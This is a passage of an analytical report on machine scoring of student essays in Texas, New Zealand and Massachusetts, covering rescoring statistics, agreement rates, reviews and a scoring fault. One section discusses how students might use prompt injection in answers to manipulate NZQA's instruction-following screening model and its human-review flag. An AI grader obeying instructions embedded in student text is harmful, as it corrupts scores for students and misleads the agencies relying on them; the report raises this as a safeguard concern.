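Rescoring can raise many essays' scores even when the first scores are as accurate as the second. Suppose every essay deserves a 5 out of 10, and every scoring, by a person or a machine, gives it a 4 a quarter of the time, a 5 half the time and a 6 a quarter of the time. If a district sends in essays at random, 31 percent will go up (three-quarters of those that first got a 4, and a quarter of those that first got a 5). Another 31 percent would go down if the state allowed it. If the district sends only essays that first got a 4, 75 percent will go up.

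In the 2024 random sample, the engine's ideas score differed from the human one on 41 to 51 percent of essays, depending on the grade, but the average scores were almost equal. A human reading would therefore have raised the ideas score on roughly a fifth to a quarter of essays chosen at random. The statewide rates of 28 and 21 percent don't look high by comparison, especially for answers that districts had picked because they thought the scores were too low. The comparison is rough, because many requests were presumably for short answers, on which people and the engine disagree much less.

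The figure state officials prefer to emphasize, the share of all answers whose scores changed, has the opposite weakness, because it mostly reflects how seldom anyone asked for rescoring. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's story, reports that scores changed on less than 0.5 percent of all written answers on the 2026 reading tests. With 3.2 million students and three answers each, the 13,300 changes would be about 0.14 percent. But districts and parents had asked about fewer than 1 percent of the answers, and scores on the rest had no chance to go up.

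Menchaca also reported that the engine had given the first score to 58 percent of the answers whose scores went up, and people to the other 42 percent. These figures aren't evidence against the engine, because it gives most of the scores. In spring 2024 it produced 71.8 percent of the final reading scores. If its scores and people's were equally likely to be raised, and districts ignored who had given each score when choosing answers to rescore, the engine should have accounted for about 72 percent of the raised scores.

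To compare them properly, we would need to know the engine's share of the 64,489 requests, which the agency does not seem to have published. The table shows how much the comparison depends on that share.

| If the engine had scored this share of the requested answers | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

The engine does better than human scorers in the first row and worse in the last. The first row seems closer to the truth, because districts that distrust the engine have no obvious reason to send mostly human-scored answers for rescoring.

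Even so, a better rate for the engine would not prove that it scores better than people do, because people get the harder answers, including many on which the engine had low confidence. On such essays in 2024, two human readers gave the same score about 12 percentage points less often than in the random sample. A second person is bound to overturn more of these scores, whoever gave the first one.

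### The English-learner test

The same comparison is less favorable to the software on another Texas test, the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS). About a million students a year take TELPAS, which determines whether the state still counts them as learning English. Until 2018, trained teachers judged students' speaking from a one-to-one conversation or from what they had observed during the year. Since then, students have spoken into a microphone and software has scored most of the recordings.

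In the four years before the change, about half of the students in grades 4 to 12 got the top score for speaking. The Texas Tribune found in 2024 that only about 10 percent had done so each year since 2018. Until 2024, a student needed the top score in all four parts of the test to pass, so the speaking part alone kept about 90 percent of students from passing. Students who don't pass often have to stay in English-support classes, which can leave no room for electives or advanced courses.

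The test changed at the same time, so the fall in scores doesn't show that the software scores too low. Talking to a computer for 45 to 90 seconds about a simple picture is harder than talking to a teacher, and some teachers may have scored their own students generously. Having people rescore a random sample of recordings could separate these causes.

The rescoring figures give some reason for concern. People scored between 17 and 23 percent of the speaking and writing answers in the six years before 2024, so the software scored about 80 percent. But it had given the first score to more than 95 percent of the answers that later went up. Its share of the raised scores was therefore larger than its share of all scores, whereas on STAAR it was smaller. As with STAAR, the software's share of the rescoring requests is unknown.

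The state raised the scores of 9 percent of the speaking tests it reviewed in 2023, compared with 13 percent the year before. In Spring Branch, a Houston-area district, scores rose for more than a third of about 800 requests in 2022 and about half of requests the next year. Districts also had little information for choosing which tests to submit. They could read their students' STAAR essays online, but educators told the Tribune that they could not get the TELPAS recordings. The agency promised easier access from the 2024–25 school year.

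### Third grade

In Dallas in 2025, 85 percent of about 450 rescored third-grade tests received higher scores. About 30 percent of the district's other rescored tests did, close to the state's rate.

How Dallas chose which tests to submit is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same district was choosing in every grade. Scores also rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests submitted across Texas, so the problem wasn't confined to Dallas. The size of the changes is even harder to explain. In nearly 40 percent of the Dallas cases, the student gained at least four points out of 10. Elizalde asked what had happened in third grade, but the agency does not appear to have published an answer.

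The rules for combining scores can turn a small disagreement into a large one. An essay that gets a zero for ideas automatically gets a zero for language conventions, and the final score is the sum of two readings. Suppose the engine gives an essay a zero for ideas, so its total is zero. If two people then each give it 1 point for ideas and 1 for conventions, the lowest scores above zero, the total rises to 4. Large gains would therefore be common if many of the raised essays had started at zero.

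The Texas essays whose scores were raised in 2025 may well have started with automatic zeros. In spring 2024 the software gave automatic zeros to 9.6 percent of third-grade essays for having eight words or fewer, and to another 5.4 percent for consisting mostly of copied text. Third graders in Ohio had lost points to a similar copying rule in 2018. This is only a guess, but the agency could easily test it by counting how many of the raised essays had started at zero, and under which rule.

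### Ratings, takeovers and the court case

Districts care about STAAR scores largely because of the state's A-to-F ratings. A district can lose its elected board after five failing grades in a row. Arlington, a large district near Dallas, sent tests back for rescoring after the state released its 2025 ratings. In December 2025, 38 of its campuses received higher scores, and some of their ratings rose from F to D. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the state took over four districts because of low STAAR results, although there is no published evidence that scoring errors caused any of the takeovers.

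Michelle Rinehart, who runs the small district of Alpine in West Texas, sent a sample of 79 tests for rescoring, and about 37 percent of the scores went up. She complained that the rating system "does not account for variability or error-margin at all". An agency official replied that districts tend to send only tests with a reasonable chance of changing, that human scores also change on review, and that this reflects "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". The official was probably right about the scoring engine, but the reply supports Rinehart's complaint about the ratings. If writing scores are inherently variable, a district that gets a C with a 79 may be no worse than one that gets a B with an 80.

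In a large district, random scoring errors mostly cancel out. Rescoring upsets this balance because it corrects only the scores that were too low. A district that sends thousands of tests for rescoring will end up with slightly better ratings than an equally good one that sends none.

In September 2026, ratings rose in 11 districts after the state's annual review of very short typed answers, which nobody had to request or pay for. The changes were well publicized but had nothing to do with the engine. In the review, experts might decide, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit, though not every increase affected a rating. That is roughly twice as many students as gained credit from the year's rescore requests.

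In August 2024 five districts sued to stop the state from publishing that year's ratings, and 28 more joined the case. They argued that machine scoring had made the results unreliable, but most of their complaints were about other matters, such as how late in the year the state had raised its standards. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but in July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case.

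The districts lost their challenge to machine scoring mainly because they brought no testing experts. Their administrators described results they could not explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The state's assessment director pointed out that these children were in first grade when schools closed in 2020. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on the committee advising Texas on its tests, testified that the engine did better than another human reader would have. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that laypeople's questions could not count as evidence against such testimony. He added that state law does not specify whether people or machines must score STAAR. It requires an independent body to find the test valid and reliable, and Ho's committee had done so. The commissioner appoints the committee, but the judges saw no evidence that he controlled its work.

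This was a reasonable reading of the law, but it left mostly unresolved whether the scores were reliable. The districts had asked for data on rescore requests and essay scores, which an expert would have needed to test the engine. A dissenting judge wanted to allow a limited search for evidence, but the majority thought the request far too broad. Without examining the scores itself, the court decided that Morath had acted legally and that the districts had not shown the scores to be unreliable.

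### Whether the engine is AI

The agency has consistently denied that its engine is AI in the usual sense of the term. Officials have argued that the engine doesn't produce text, as ChatGPT does, and doesn't learn from one answer to the next. Ho similarly said that the phrase "AI scoring" makes people imagine somebody casually pasting essays into ChatGPT.

Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, disagreed. He told The Austin Chronicle that the process is the same because in both cases people train a model on existing examples and then use it to rate new ones. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, also called the engine AI but thought the label mattered less than whether anyone would keep checking the engine over the years, because "people stop checking."

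Stroup is right by the usual definition, because machine learning is a branch of AI. The agency is also right that the engine is not a generative model, which can give the same essay different scores on different runs.

The claim that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next is true but a little misleading, because a few days after the spring 2024 tests ended, Cambium refitted it on that year's answers and used the new version to rescore them all. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency wrote of "training" the engine on student responses, but the technical report on the spring 2024 tests uses "programming" instead. Somebody seems to have replaced the word throughout, because the report also mentions "programmed human raters".

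None of this affects how accurate the scores are. But parents who hear that a system is not AI and then learn that it derives its scoring rules from thousands of examples may reasonably wonder what else they have misunderstood.

### The law that replaces STAAR

In the summer of 2025, Texas legislators debated whether to replace STAAR, and one House bill would have banned using AI to score written answers. The law they passed, House Bill 8, replaces STAAR with a new set of tests starting in the 2027–28 school year. It also requires people to rescore certain reading and language arts tests without anyone having to request it.

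With the high school tests of December 2025, the Texas Education Agency began rescoring some essays without waiting for a request. Under the policy in its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a person rescores the essay of any student who is one point short of the next level, such as a pass. This may partly explain why fewer requests succeeded in 2026, if the agency had already raised some of the scores most likely to improve.

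Automatic rescoring is clearly better for these students than the request system, because it doesn't depend on their district looking for errors and nobody risks $50. It also uses human readers where one point makes the most difference.

The rescoring is still one-sided, because essays from students one point above the line are not rescored. That is defensible when failing can mean remedial classes or a harder route to graduation. But if even a fifth of the rescored essays go up, a fifth of the students who would have narrowly missed a level will now reach it. Results from December 2025 onward will then look better than earlier ones, even if students write no better.

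## 2024 to 2026: New Zealand adopts machine scoring with human checks

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the country's school exams, adopted machine scoring to get faster results. It told its minister not to expect savings, whereas Texas had turned to machine scoring mainly to save money. NZQA uses it on only one short writing test, but students who fail that test can leave school without a qualification.

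New Zealand's main school qualification is the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA). RNZ's *More students passing maths and reading, fewer in writing* (2025) explains that students cannot receive any NCEA certificate until they pass online tests in reading, writing and numeracy. Until the end of 2027, they can earn 20 alternative credits instead. Schools offer the tests twice a year, and many students first take them in Year 10, at 14 or 15, so those who fail can usually try again.

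About 15,000 senior students had still not met the requirement at the end of 2025, according to RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026). They made up 9 percent of students in Year 13, the last year of school, and 15 percent of those in Year 12. In schools serving the poorest communities, 26 percent of Year 12 students had not met it. Many of these students may have failed reading or numeracy rather than writing, and there is no published evidence that scoring errors kept them from meeting the requirement. The pass rate in writing barely changed when machine scoring began, from 55.7 percent in May 2024 to 55.3 percent in May 2025. This is weak evidence about the engine, because NZQA sets a new cut score after each round, partly so that a harder test doesn't lower the results.

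### Faster results

The writing test has a multiple-choice section and two written answers, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. In 2024 NZQA contracted more than 100 markers for it, and the results took nine weeks, which left students who failed only five weeks before the next round. NZQA acknowledged in *Information on May co-requisite results release 2025* (2025) that schools had asked for quicker results.

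In September 2024, NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, proposed to the education minister, Erica Stanford, that an outside company's engine score the written answers while people checked 10 percent of scripts, about 6,000 (Klinkum, 2024, *Co-requisite Assessments Results Release dates*). This would take one week instead of five, although moving the scores into NZQA's old computer system would take another two weeks. He warned that Australian plans for machine scoring had suffered from a lack of confidence among educators, and he considered human checks essential to winning that confidence in New Zealand.

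By March 2025 Klinkum planned to check 40 percent of scripts. In *Shortened timeframes for NCEA co-requisite results release May 2025 update* (2025), he told Stanford that people would re-mark about 20,000 scripts within one or two points of the cut score, and that their marks would override the engine's. Re-marking would take until about four weeks after the tests, so the checks would use up much of the time the engine saved. NZQA could accept the delay because it doesn't release results during school holidays. Writing results ready after five weeks would have waited another week and a half anyway.

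In July NZQA gave Stanford talking points about AI, which Klinkum later released in reply to an official information request. According to these, machine scoring helped deliver results 3.5 weeks faster. NZQA's briefings imply that writing results came about two and a half weeks faster, in six and a half weeks instead of nine. The larger figure matches the reading test, which is entirely multiple choice, but it may instead refer to when the writing results were ready rather than when students received them.

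Klinkum had told the minister's office in March that there would be no savings in the short to medium term. NZQA would pay fewer markers, but the cost of connecting the engine to its other systems would offset that.

### What 80 percent agreement meant

The main evidence for going ahead was a pilot on about 36,000 scripts from September 2024. Both people and an engine marked the scripts, and students received the human marks. The two sets of marks agreed about 80 percent of the time, apparently on whether the student had passed. RNZ's *Artificial intelligence exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that Klinkum told MPs this was the same as if humans did the marking.

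The evidence for that comparison is weak. Klinkum gave the minister three rates of agreement between people: 87 percent when supervisors check the marking of end-of-year exams, 83 percent when students ask for a mark to be reconsidered, and 75 percent when NZQA reviews work that schools have marked. He called these figures proxies in an email to her office. They all come from other assessments, and none shows how often two people agree when they mark the writing test independently. NZQA had 900 student essays check-marked in late 2024 to test the quality of its data. That might have produced a proper comparison, but the documents it has released don't seem to include the result.

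The same email included estimates for a test taken by 50,000 students. Having people re-mark the 5,000 scripts closest to the cut score would raise agreement from 80 to 83 percent, and re-marking 20,000 would raise it to 93 percent.

In terms of students, the engine alone would give 10,000 of them a different result from a human marker. Checking 20,000 scripts would settle 6,500 of these cases and leave 3,500. All 3,500 would be among the 30,000 scripts that nobody checked, so a person would have reversed the result for about 12 percent of the unchecked students. (In some of these cases the person would presumably have been wrong.)

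In June 2025 Klinkum told MPs that the engine and the checks together gave an agreement rate "far higher than human-to-human", as Seah reports in *NZQA*. This is partly true by definition, because the estimate counts the two marks as agreeing once a person's mark replaces the engine's. A human marker's agreement rate would rise in the same way if a second person could override the marker on 40 percent of scripts.

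### "Over a third" or 40 percent

NZQA has given two figures for how much of the machine's scoring people checked in the first live round, in May 2025. Klinkum told MPs in April and June that it was 40 percent. The July talking points put it at "over a third", and the questions and answers sent with them specify 36 percent.

People checked a smaller share of scripts than planned, mostly because there were more scripts than expected. The plan was to check 20,000 of 50,000, or 40 percent. The engine scored more than 55,000, and people checked 36 percent of them, or about 20,000.

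Forty-three experienced markers did the checks. NZQA (2025), a reply to a public request, says that they re-marked answers within 1.5 points of the boundary between passing and failing. Over a third of the scripts fell within this narrow band. The checks were therefore well targeted, but with so many scores near the boundary, a small systematic error by the engine or the markers could change many results.

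NZQA formally sets the cut score only after marking, so it has to choose which scripts people will check based on the cut score it expects. If the final cut score is a point higher or lower, people may not have checked some of the scripts closest to it.

### Two engines

The company whose engine scored the May 2025 test had more than 20 years' experience in the field, but NZQA did not name it. The engine was trained on human scores from three earlier rounds of the test.

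The person who made the request had also asked how NZQA discouraged cheating, such as by prompt injection, which means writing instructions to an AI in an answer. NZQA replied that this would not affect the engine because it had been trained on human scores. The engine was probably safe, but that isn't a good reason. A conventional engine is protected because it can only produce scores and can't follow instructions. NZQA also didn't address padding or memorized passages, which have been bigger problems for engines elsewhere.

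The commercial engine scored both rounds in 2025. NZQA's data scientists built their own engine in 2024, tried it on the September 2025 test and used it for live scoring in May 2026, according to the agency's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

NZQA's engine uses a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model related to the one AQA tried in England. It has separate versions for the short and long answers, and gives each answer 0 to 4 points on four criteria: accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), content, language and structure. A generative model screens answers for off-topic writing and safety concerns, and another component writes explanations of the scores.

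The screening model does follow instructions, so NZQA's assurance about prompt injection doesn't cover the new system. Dong and Darr warned in August 2026 that students might try to manipulate the flag that sends their answers to a person, though they thought students were unlikely to know how it worked. They were also unsure whether the screening would catch an answer that just copied the question or the marking criteria.

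### The reviews before NZQA's engine went live

NZQA commissioned two independent reviews of its own engine in late 2025. ClearPoint, a technology company, examined the software in September and October. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) compared the engine's scores with human marks. NZCER is independent of the engine's developers, but it helps NZQA set the cut scores for these tests.

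ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) found that the engine worked well but that much of what a live system needs was missing. NZQA had no documented procedures for tracking versions of the engine, monitoring its performance or going back to an earlier version. Parts of the requirements were still marked "to be confirmed", and the component that explains scores had not been properly tested. In a test on 1,000 answers, every answer the off-topic filter flagged was off topic (100 percent precision), but a filter can achieve that and still miss most off-topic answers.

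ClearPoint's most worrying finding, which also affects human marking, was that NZQA had no direct access to the answers students submitted. NZQA rebuilt them from snapshots that the testing system had saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, and nothing in the data definitively identified the final version. A student could therefore have corrected a paragraph in the last minute and received a score for the uncorrected one.

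*NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared the engine's scores with human markers' scores on more than 37,000 answers from May 2025. In six cases the scores were more than two points apart on a criterion because part of the essay had gone missing before the engine scored it. NZQA said its new screening would catch such cases. But the reviewers found these six only because people had marked the same essays and the scores were very different. Smaller losses of text, or losses in scripts that nobody checked, could have gone unnoticed.

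Dong and colleagues otherwise judged the engine ready for use with continued human checks. Its QWK averaged 0.72 per criterion, compared with about 0.6 between two people. The human figure again came from other writing tests.

Their explanation for why the engine gave few 4s is unconvincing. They wrote that this did not indicate any limitation because the sample came mostly from near the cut score, but people gave plenty of 4s in the same sample. On one question, people gave 912 answers a 4 for content, and the engine gave only 52 of those a 4. This would seldom change who passes, but it suggests that the engine was poor at recognizing the best work.

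NZCER published its review in February 2026 and ClearPoint followed in March, both before NZQA's engine went live in May. But the commercial engine had already scored two rounds of tests by then, and NZQA does not appear to have published an independent review of it. In August, after NZQA's engine had completed its first live round, a second ClearPoint report, which NZQA quotes, concluded that NZQA had largely addressed the earlier recommendations.

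### The August 2026 review

In May 2026, people re-marked about 16,500 scripts without seeing the engine's scores. Dong and Darr used 32,406 answers from these scripts to review the engine's first live round. The table compares these results with the same engine's results on the 2025 tests.

| | May 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine used for live scoring | Commercial | Commercial | NZQA's own |
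| **Results for NZQA's own engine** | | | |
| Exact agreement per criterion | 79.7% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| QWK per criterion | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Exact agreement on an answer's total | Not reported | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| QWK on an answer's total | Not reported | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| Average difference from people, per criterion | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

The engine improved on most measures between September and May, and retraining may be the reason. But the questions, students and choice of scripts also changed, and the May 2025 figures use a slightly shorter scale.

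It may seem strange that exact agreement falls from 80 percent on each criterion to 40 percent on the total. An answer's total is the sum of four scores. If the engine has a 0.796 chance of matching a person on each one, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that it matches on all four is

$$0.796^4 \approx 0.40$$

The real relationship is more complicated, because errors on different criteria are related and can cancel out. The machine's total was within one point of the human total 84.5 percent of the time, on a scale of 0 to 16.

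Agreement was lowest on accuracy, with a QWK between 0.65 and 0.71 depending on the question. Australia's engine was similarly weak on punctuation. Overall, New Zealand's engine gave slightly lower scores than people did, by an average of 0.29 points per answer.

The engine barely separates content, language and structure, with 2026 correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 between their scores. Rounding to whole numbers explains some of this, since the unrounded scores correlate at 0.79 to 0.90, but human scores for the three criteria still differ much more from one another. NZQA sends students who fail feedback reports showing what to work on. If those reports use the engine's criterion scores, they may be least informative for students well below the cut score, who probably need the most help and whose scripts humans are less likely to check.

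### Why the sample can't show overall accuracy

People did not re-mark a random selection of scripts in May 2026. They re-marked three groups:

- about 5,500 that the software had flagged for low confidence or a safety concern
- up to 1,000 to which the engine had given very low or very high scores
- about 10,000 near the expected cut score

This is a sensible way to choose scripts for checking, but a poor way to measure the engine's overall accuracy, because nobody marked the other 70 percent. The review would have reported 79.6 percent agreement however well the engine did on those scripts. The engine's overall rate of agreement with people would be 87 percent if it matched them on 90 percent of the criterion scores in the unmarked scripts, but 73 percent if it matched them on only 70 percent.

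The flagged scripts are probably harder to score than average, so the true rate may well be higher. QWK is even harder to predict because it also depends on how spread out the scores are.

Dong and Darr acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts to the checks. With 1,000, NZQA could estimate an agreement rate of around 80 percent to within about two and a half percentage points. It could make room for the sample by no longer checking blank answers, which made up about a quarter of the low-confidence group (1,360 answers) in September 2025.

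The review also doesn't seem to report how often the engine and a person would have disagreed about whether a student passed. Its 79.6 percent figure is about single criteria, unlike the pilot's 80 percent, which appears to be about passing.

Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could check fewer scripts near the cut score, or let markers see the engine's scores, because the engine agrees well with human markers there. NZQA is considering their recommendations. It should find out the pass/fail figure before making either change, because a one-point difference can mean failing for a student on the cut score. If markers saw the engine's scores, agreement would probably rise even if the engine got no better.

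### Results for different groups

Dong and Darr found no substantial differences by gender, ethnicity or disadvantage in how well the engine agreed with people. Exact agreement was 80.7 percent for Māori students and 79.1 percent for others, and 79.6 percent for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. The results by gender are less informative because the data lacked a gender for nearly half of the answers.

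The average scores are a little less reassuring. The table shows how far Pacific students scored below others, and how far students facing the most socioeconomic barriers scored below those facing the fewest. The gaps are in points per criterion, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4.

| Question | Disadvantage gap: people | Disadvantage gap: engine | Pacific gap: people | Pacific gap: engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
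| Week 1, short answer | 0.155 | 0.174 | 0.071 | 0.098 |
| Week 1, long answer | 0.203 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Week 2, short answer | 0.212 | 0.252 | 0.072 | 0.098 |
| Week 2, long answer | 0.221 | 0.276 | 0.124 | 0.162 |

The gap was wider in the engine's scores than in the human scores in all eight comparisons. The gap between Māori and other students was also wider on all four questions, though by less. The largest difference, 0.055 points, is about 0.09 standard deviations. That is just under ETS's limit of 0.10, although ETS uses a slightly different measure.

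These differences are small, and the human scores may be the inaccurate ones. For the most disadvantaged students in week 2, the differences total about 0.4 points out of 32 across the two answers. That would affect few results as long as people re-mark the scripts near the cut score. The differences are another reason to be careful about reducing those checks.

### Objections

Principals have complained more about the tests than about the engine. Ragne Maxwell, the principal of Porirua College, told RNZ that some students who could read, write and do maths were failing the online tests and losing hope. Simon Fuller of Mākoura College said the tests did not suit many boys, neurodiverse students or schools in poor communities. If they are right, the problem is in what the tests measure, and even an engine that agreed perfectly with human markers would not fix it.

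In the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*, a union objected to machine scoring itself and warned of its risks. NZQA's July 2025 talking points partly address this by describing AI as "a member of the team" whose work subject specialists check. That description fits the scripts near the cut score, but in May 2025 no person re-marked the written answers in 64 percent of scripts. The engine also replaced some human work, since NZQA needed 43 markers instead of more than 100. NZQA values what teachers learn from marking, but fewer of them now do it.

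The Ministry of Education and NZQA had meanwhile told teachers to avoid marking with AI tools, because the tools might be unfair after being trained on too little work by young New Zealanders. NZQA used machine scoring itself, but its engines were trained on thousands of New Zealand scripts, while a teacher would probably be using a general chatbot.

NZQA told Radio NZ in 2024 that schools can ask for a student's result to be confirmed if they doubt it. NZQA does not seem to have published how many results have changed this way since machine scoring began, so they can't be compared with the Texas rescoring record.

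### What the minister asked for, and what comes next

According to NZQA's documents, officials, not ministers, decide when to use AI in assessment. This made adoption much easier than in Australia, where ministers from every state had a say. Klinkum kept Stanford informed, and his early briefings were fairly careful. In March 2025 he told her that the writing test suited machine scoring because its requirements were tightly defined, and that it was too early to judge how far AI could mark end-of-year exams.

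That July, the minister's office asked NZQA to plan publicity about its "world-leading use of AI in assessment". The talking points that followed described the May results as at least as accurate as human marking. No direct comparison in the published evidence supports this, because NZQA had no figure for how often two human markers give the same score on the test.

They also listed pilots of machine scoring on selected end-of-year NCEA exams as a next step, along with using AI to help write exams and choose which school-marked work to review. NZQA promised to test any new system on old exam answers and to use it only if the results were at least as good as human work. Klinkum withheld in full NZQA's August 2025 report to the minister on future options for work that schools mark themselves.

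In their review, Dong and Darr wrote that extending machine scoring to each new exam would require a redesigned engine, its own training data and separate checks of accuracy and fairness. In its August report, ClearPoint recommended further improvements, ideally before NZQA added more engines or tests.

The writing test may not last. *Final NCEA Factsheet 10 Sept 2025* (2025) describes a government proposal to replace the literacy and numeracy requirement with a separate Foundational Award, which most students would complete in Year 11. The format of its tests was still undecided. If the writing tasks change, NZQA will probably need people to mark thousands of new answers before it can use its scoring engine on the new tasks.

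## 2025 to 2026: a scoring error in Massachusetts and wider use in New Jersey

In 2025, a scoring error in Massachusetts gave about 1,400 essays scores that the state later had to replace. In Texas, by contrast, two careful readers might have disagreed about many of the scores that districts disputed.

### From second reader to first

The test was the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), which the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs. DESE began looking into machine scoring in 2018, mainly to return results sooner. Massachusetts DESE (2018) also mentioned possible "significant cost savings" over time. The department tried an engine on one essay question from the 2017 test, then on one question per grade from the 2018 tests for grades 3 to 8, after students had received their human scores. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and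 Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the second trial covered almost 400,000 answers, and the engine met the state's criteria on nearly all measures.

The engine's first official job, from 2021, was to check human scorers. Massachusetts DESE's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* (2024) describes how this worked on ten essay questions in grades 3 to 8. People scored every answer, and Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor scored 10 percent of them again. If the two scores were no more than a point apart, the person's score stood. Otherwise, a senior scorer decided.

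The engine performed well. To monitor accuracy, the companies mixed in answers for which senior staff had already decided the correct scores. The engine matched those scores at least as often as people did on eight of the ten questions for ideas and on all ten for language conventions. Unlike Australia's engine, it was also mostly better than people at recognizing top-scoring ideas, but each question had at most 136 of these pre-scored answers, and probably few of them had the top score.

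In 2024 Massachusetts DESE signed a new five-year, $179.6 million contract with Cognia, which already ran the test. Johnston (2024), in *Update on MCAS Contract*, told the state board to expect faster results through "increased use of automated scoring". By 2025 the engine and the human scorers had swapped roles. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that in grades 3 to 8 the engine gives the first score and people check 10 percent. A person scores any essay the engine can't. In grade 10, a person and the engine both score every essay.

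The share of essays with two scores stayed at 10 percent, but an engine fault could do much more harm after the swap. In 2023, if the engine had given a good essay a zero, the large gap between the two scores would have sent the essay to a senior scorer, and the student would have lost nothing. In 2025, the same zero went into the student's results unless the essay was in the 10 percent that people checked. DESE doesn't name the engine it used in 2025, so the good results from 2023 may not apply to it.

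### The zero in Lowell

Massachusetts gives schools early results so that they can plan for the next year and report problems. In *Using MCAS Early Release Data*, a training session for schools, Cullen and Kelley (2025) said the release would include scores on individual questions and about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8. They asked schools to look for clerical problems, such as missing tests and wrong student details, but didn't mention doubtful essay scores. Their slides included essays among the "hand-scored" items, presumably a label left over from earlier years.

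In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, a city near Boston, noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays, and told the principal and the district. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, compared three essays with their scores. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

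The first two differences could be ordinary disagreement between readers, but the third is very unlikely to be. Six points is also a lot for one child to lose, since the English test has only 44 points in grades 3 and 4 and 48 in grade 5.

After DESE learned of the problem, Cognia investigated, had the affected essays rescored and rechecked the score distributions of randomly selected batches. DESE said the error affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, and was resolved by early August. Official results were not due until mid-September and families usually get their reports in the fall, so they should have received the corrected scores. The department explained the error publicly only in September, after the television station NBC10 had reported it.

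Boston.com reported that the fault affected an average of one or two students in each district where it occurred. That is too low if the other figures are correct, because 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. No student writes more than two essays on the test, so the fault must have changed the scores of at least 700 students, or about five per district.

DESE has described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. The engine may have received blank or incomplete text, which would explain a zero for a good essay better than a misjudgment of the writing would, but this is only a guess. Reviewers in New Zealand found six answers with badly wrong scores for this reason. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to judge whether Cognia found every wrong score. If the fault lasted for a known period, Cognia could have had everything from that period rescored. If it had to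 search for scores that looked odd, it would have found the zeros easily but could have missed an essay that had lost one point.

DESE said it releases early results partly to catch errors like this one. The early release did catch it, but largely by luck. Schools could read only about half of the essays, so roughly 700 of the wrong scores were probably on essays that no teacher could see. Teachers could have noticed hundreds of others, but the published accounts mention only one teacher who noticed any.

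### What a 10 percent check can catch

The 1,400 essays were 0.19 percent of the total. That figure includes only the essays affected by this fault and leaves out ordinary disagreements about scores, so it isn't the engine's error rate. In 2023, two scorers of the same essay in grades 3 to 8 gave different scores 26 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the grade and the trait.

If people read a random 10 percent of the 750,000 essays, they almost certainly read some of the faulty ones, probably about 140. But they could easily have missed the pattern, because agencies usually monitor an engine by its average agreement with human scorers, and 140 essays out of 75,000 barely change that average.

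Suppose the essays were split evenly among ten questions, so that people checked 7,500 answers to each. Suppose also that people and the engine normally agree exactly on 70 percent of answers, but never on a faulty one. The table shows the resulting agreement rate for a question.

| | Faulty essays among the 7,500 checked | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 70.0% |
| Fault spread evenly over all ten questions | 14 | 69.9% |
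| Fault confined to this question | 140 | 68.7% |

With 7,500 answers, chance alone typically moves the rate by about half a point, so a fall of 0.1 points would be indistinguishable from chance. A fall of 1.3 points might be noticed, but the engine would still be well above the 65 percent that Massachusetts required before using an engine in 2023.

A check like this is good at finding an engine that scores badly in general, but the Massachusetts engine may have scored most essays normally and failed completely on a small group. If that group was, for example, the essays it scored during one hour, agreement for that hour would have fallen to almost nothing, but only someone who calculated agreement hour by hour would have seen the drop.

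Crocker-Roberge saw advantages in AI scoring because schools get their results sooner, but she suggested that the "90-10 ratio" of AI to human scoring might not yet be accurate enough for high-stakes results. If people had checked 20 percent of essays, they could have corrected another 140 of the wrong scores, but more than 1,100 would have remained, and the agreement rates in the table would have been the same.

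Looking at the worst disagreements instead of the average would take less work. In 2023 two scores for the same trait were more than a point apart at most 3 percent of the time, and a gap as large as the one in Lowell must be extremely rare. Even one should be enough to prompt an investigation. If the 2023 rule still applied, senior scorers may have corrected dozens of these essays one at a time without anyone asking why the engine had been so far off. A person could also read every long essay that gets a zero, much as New Zealand checks some of its engine's lowest scores.

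Massachusetts doesn't appear to have changed its contract with Cognia or the 10 percent check in response. The department's scoring page, last updated on September 26, 2025, still lists 10 percent. Massachusetts DESE's *Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Transition* says the test design would stay the same in 2026, with new types of writing questions expected in spring 2027.

### New Jersey's road to 90 percent

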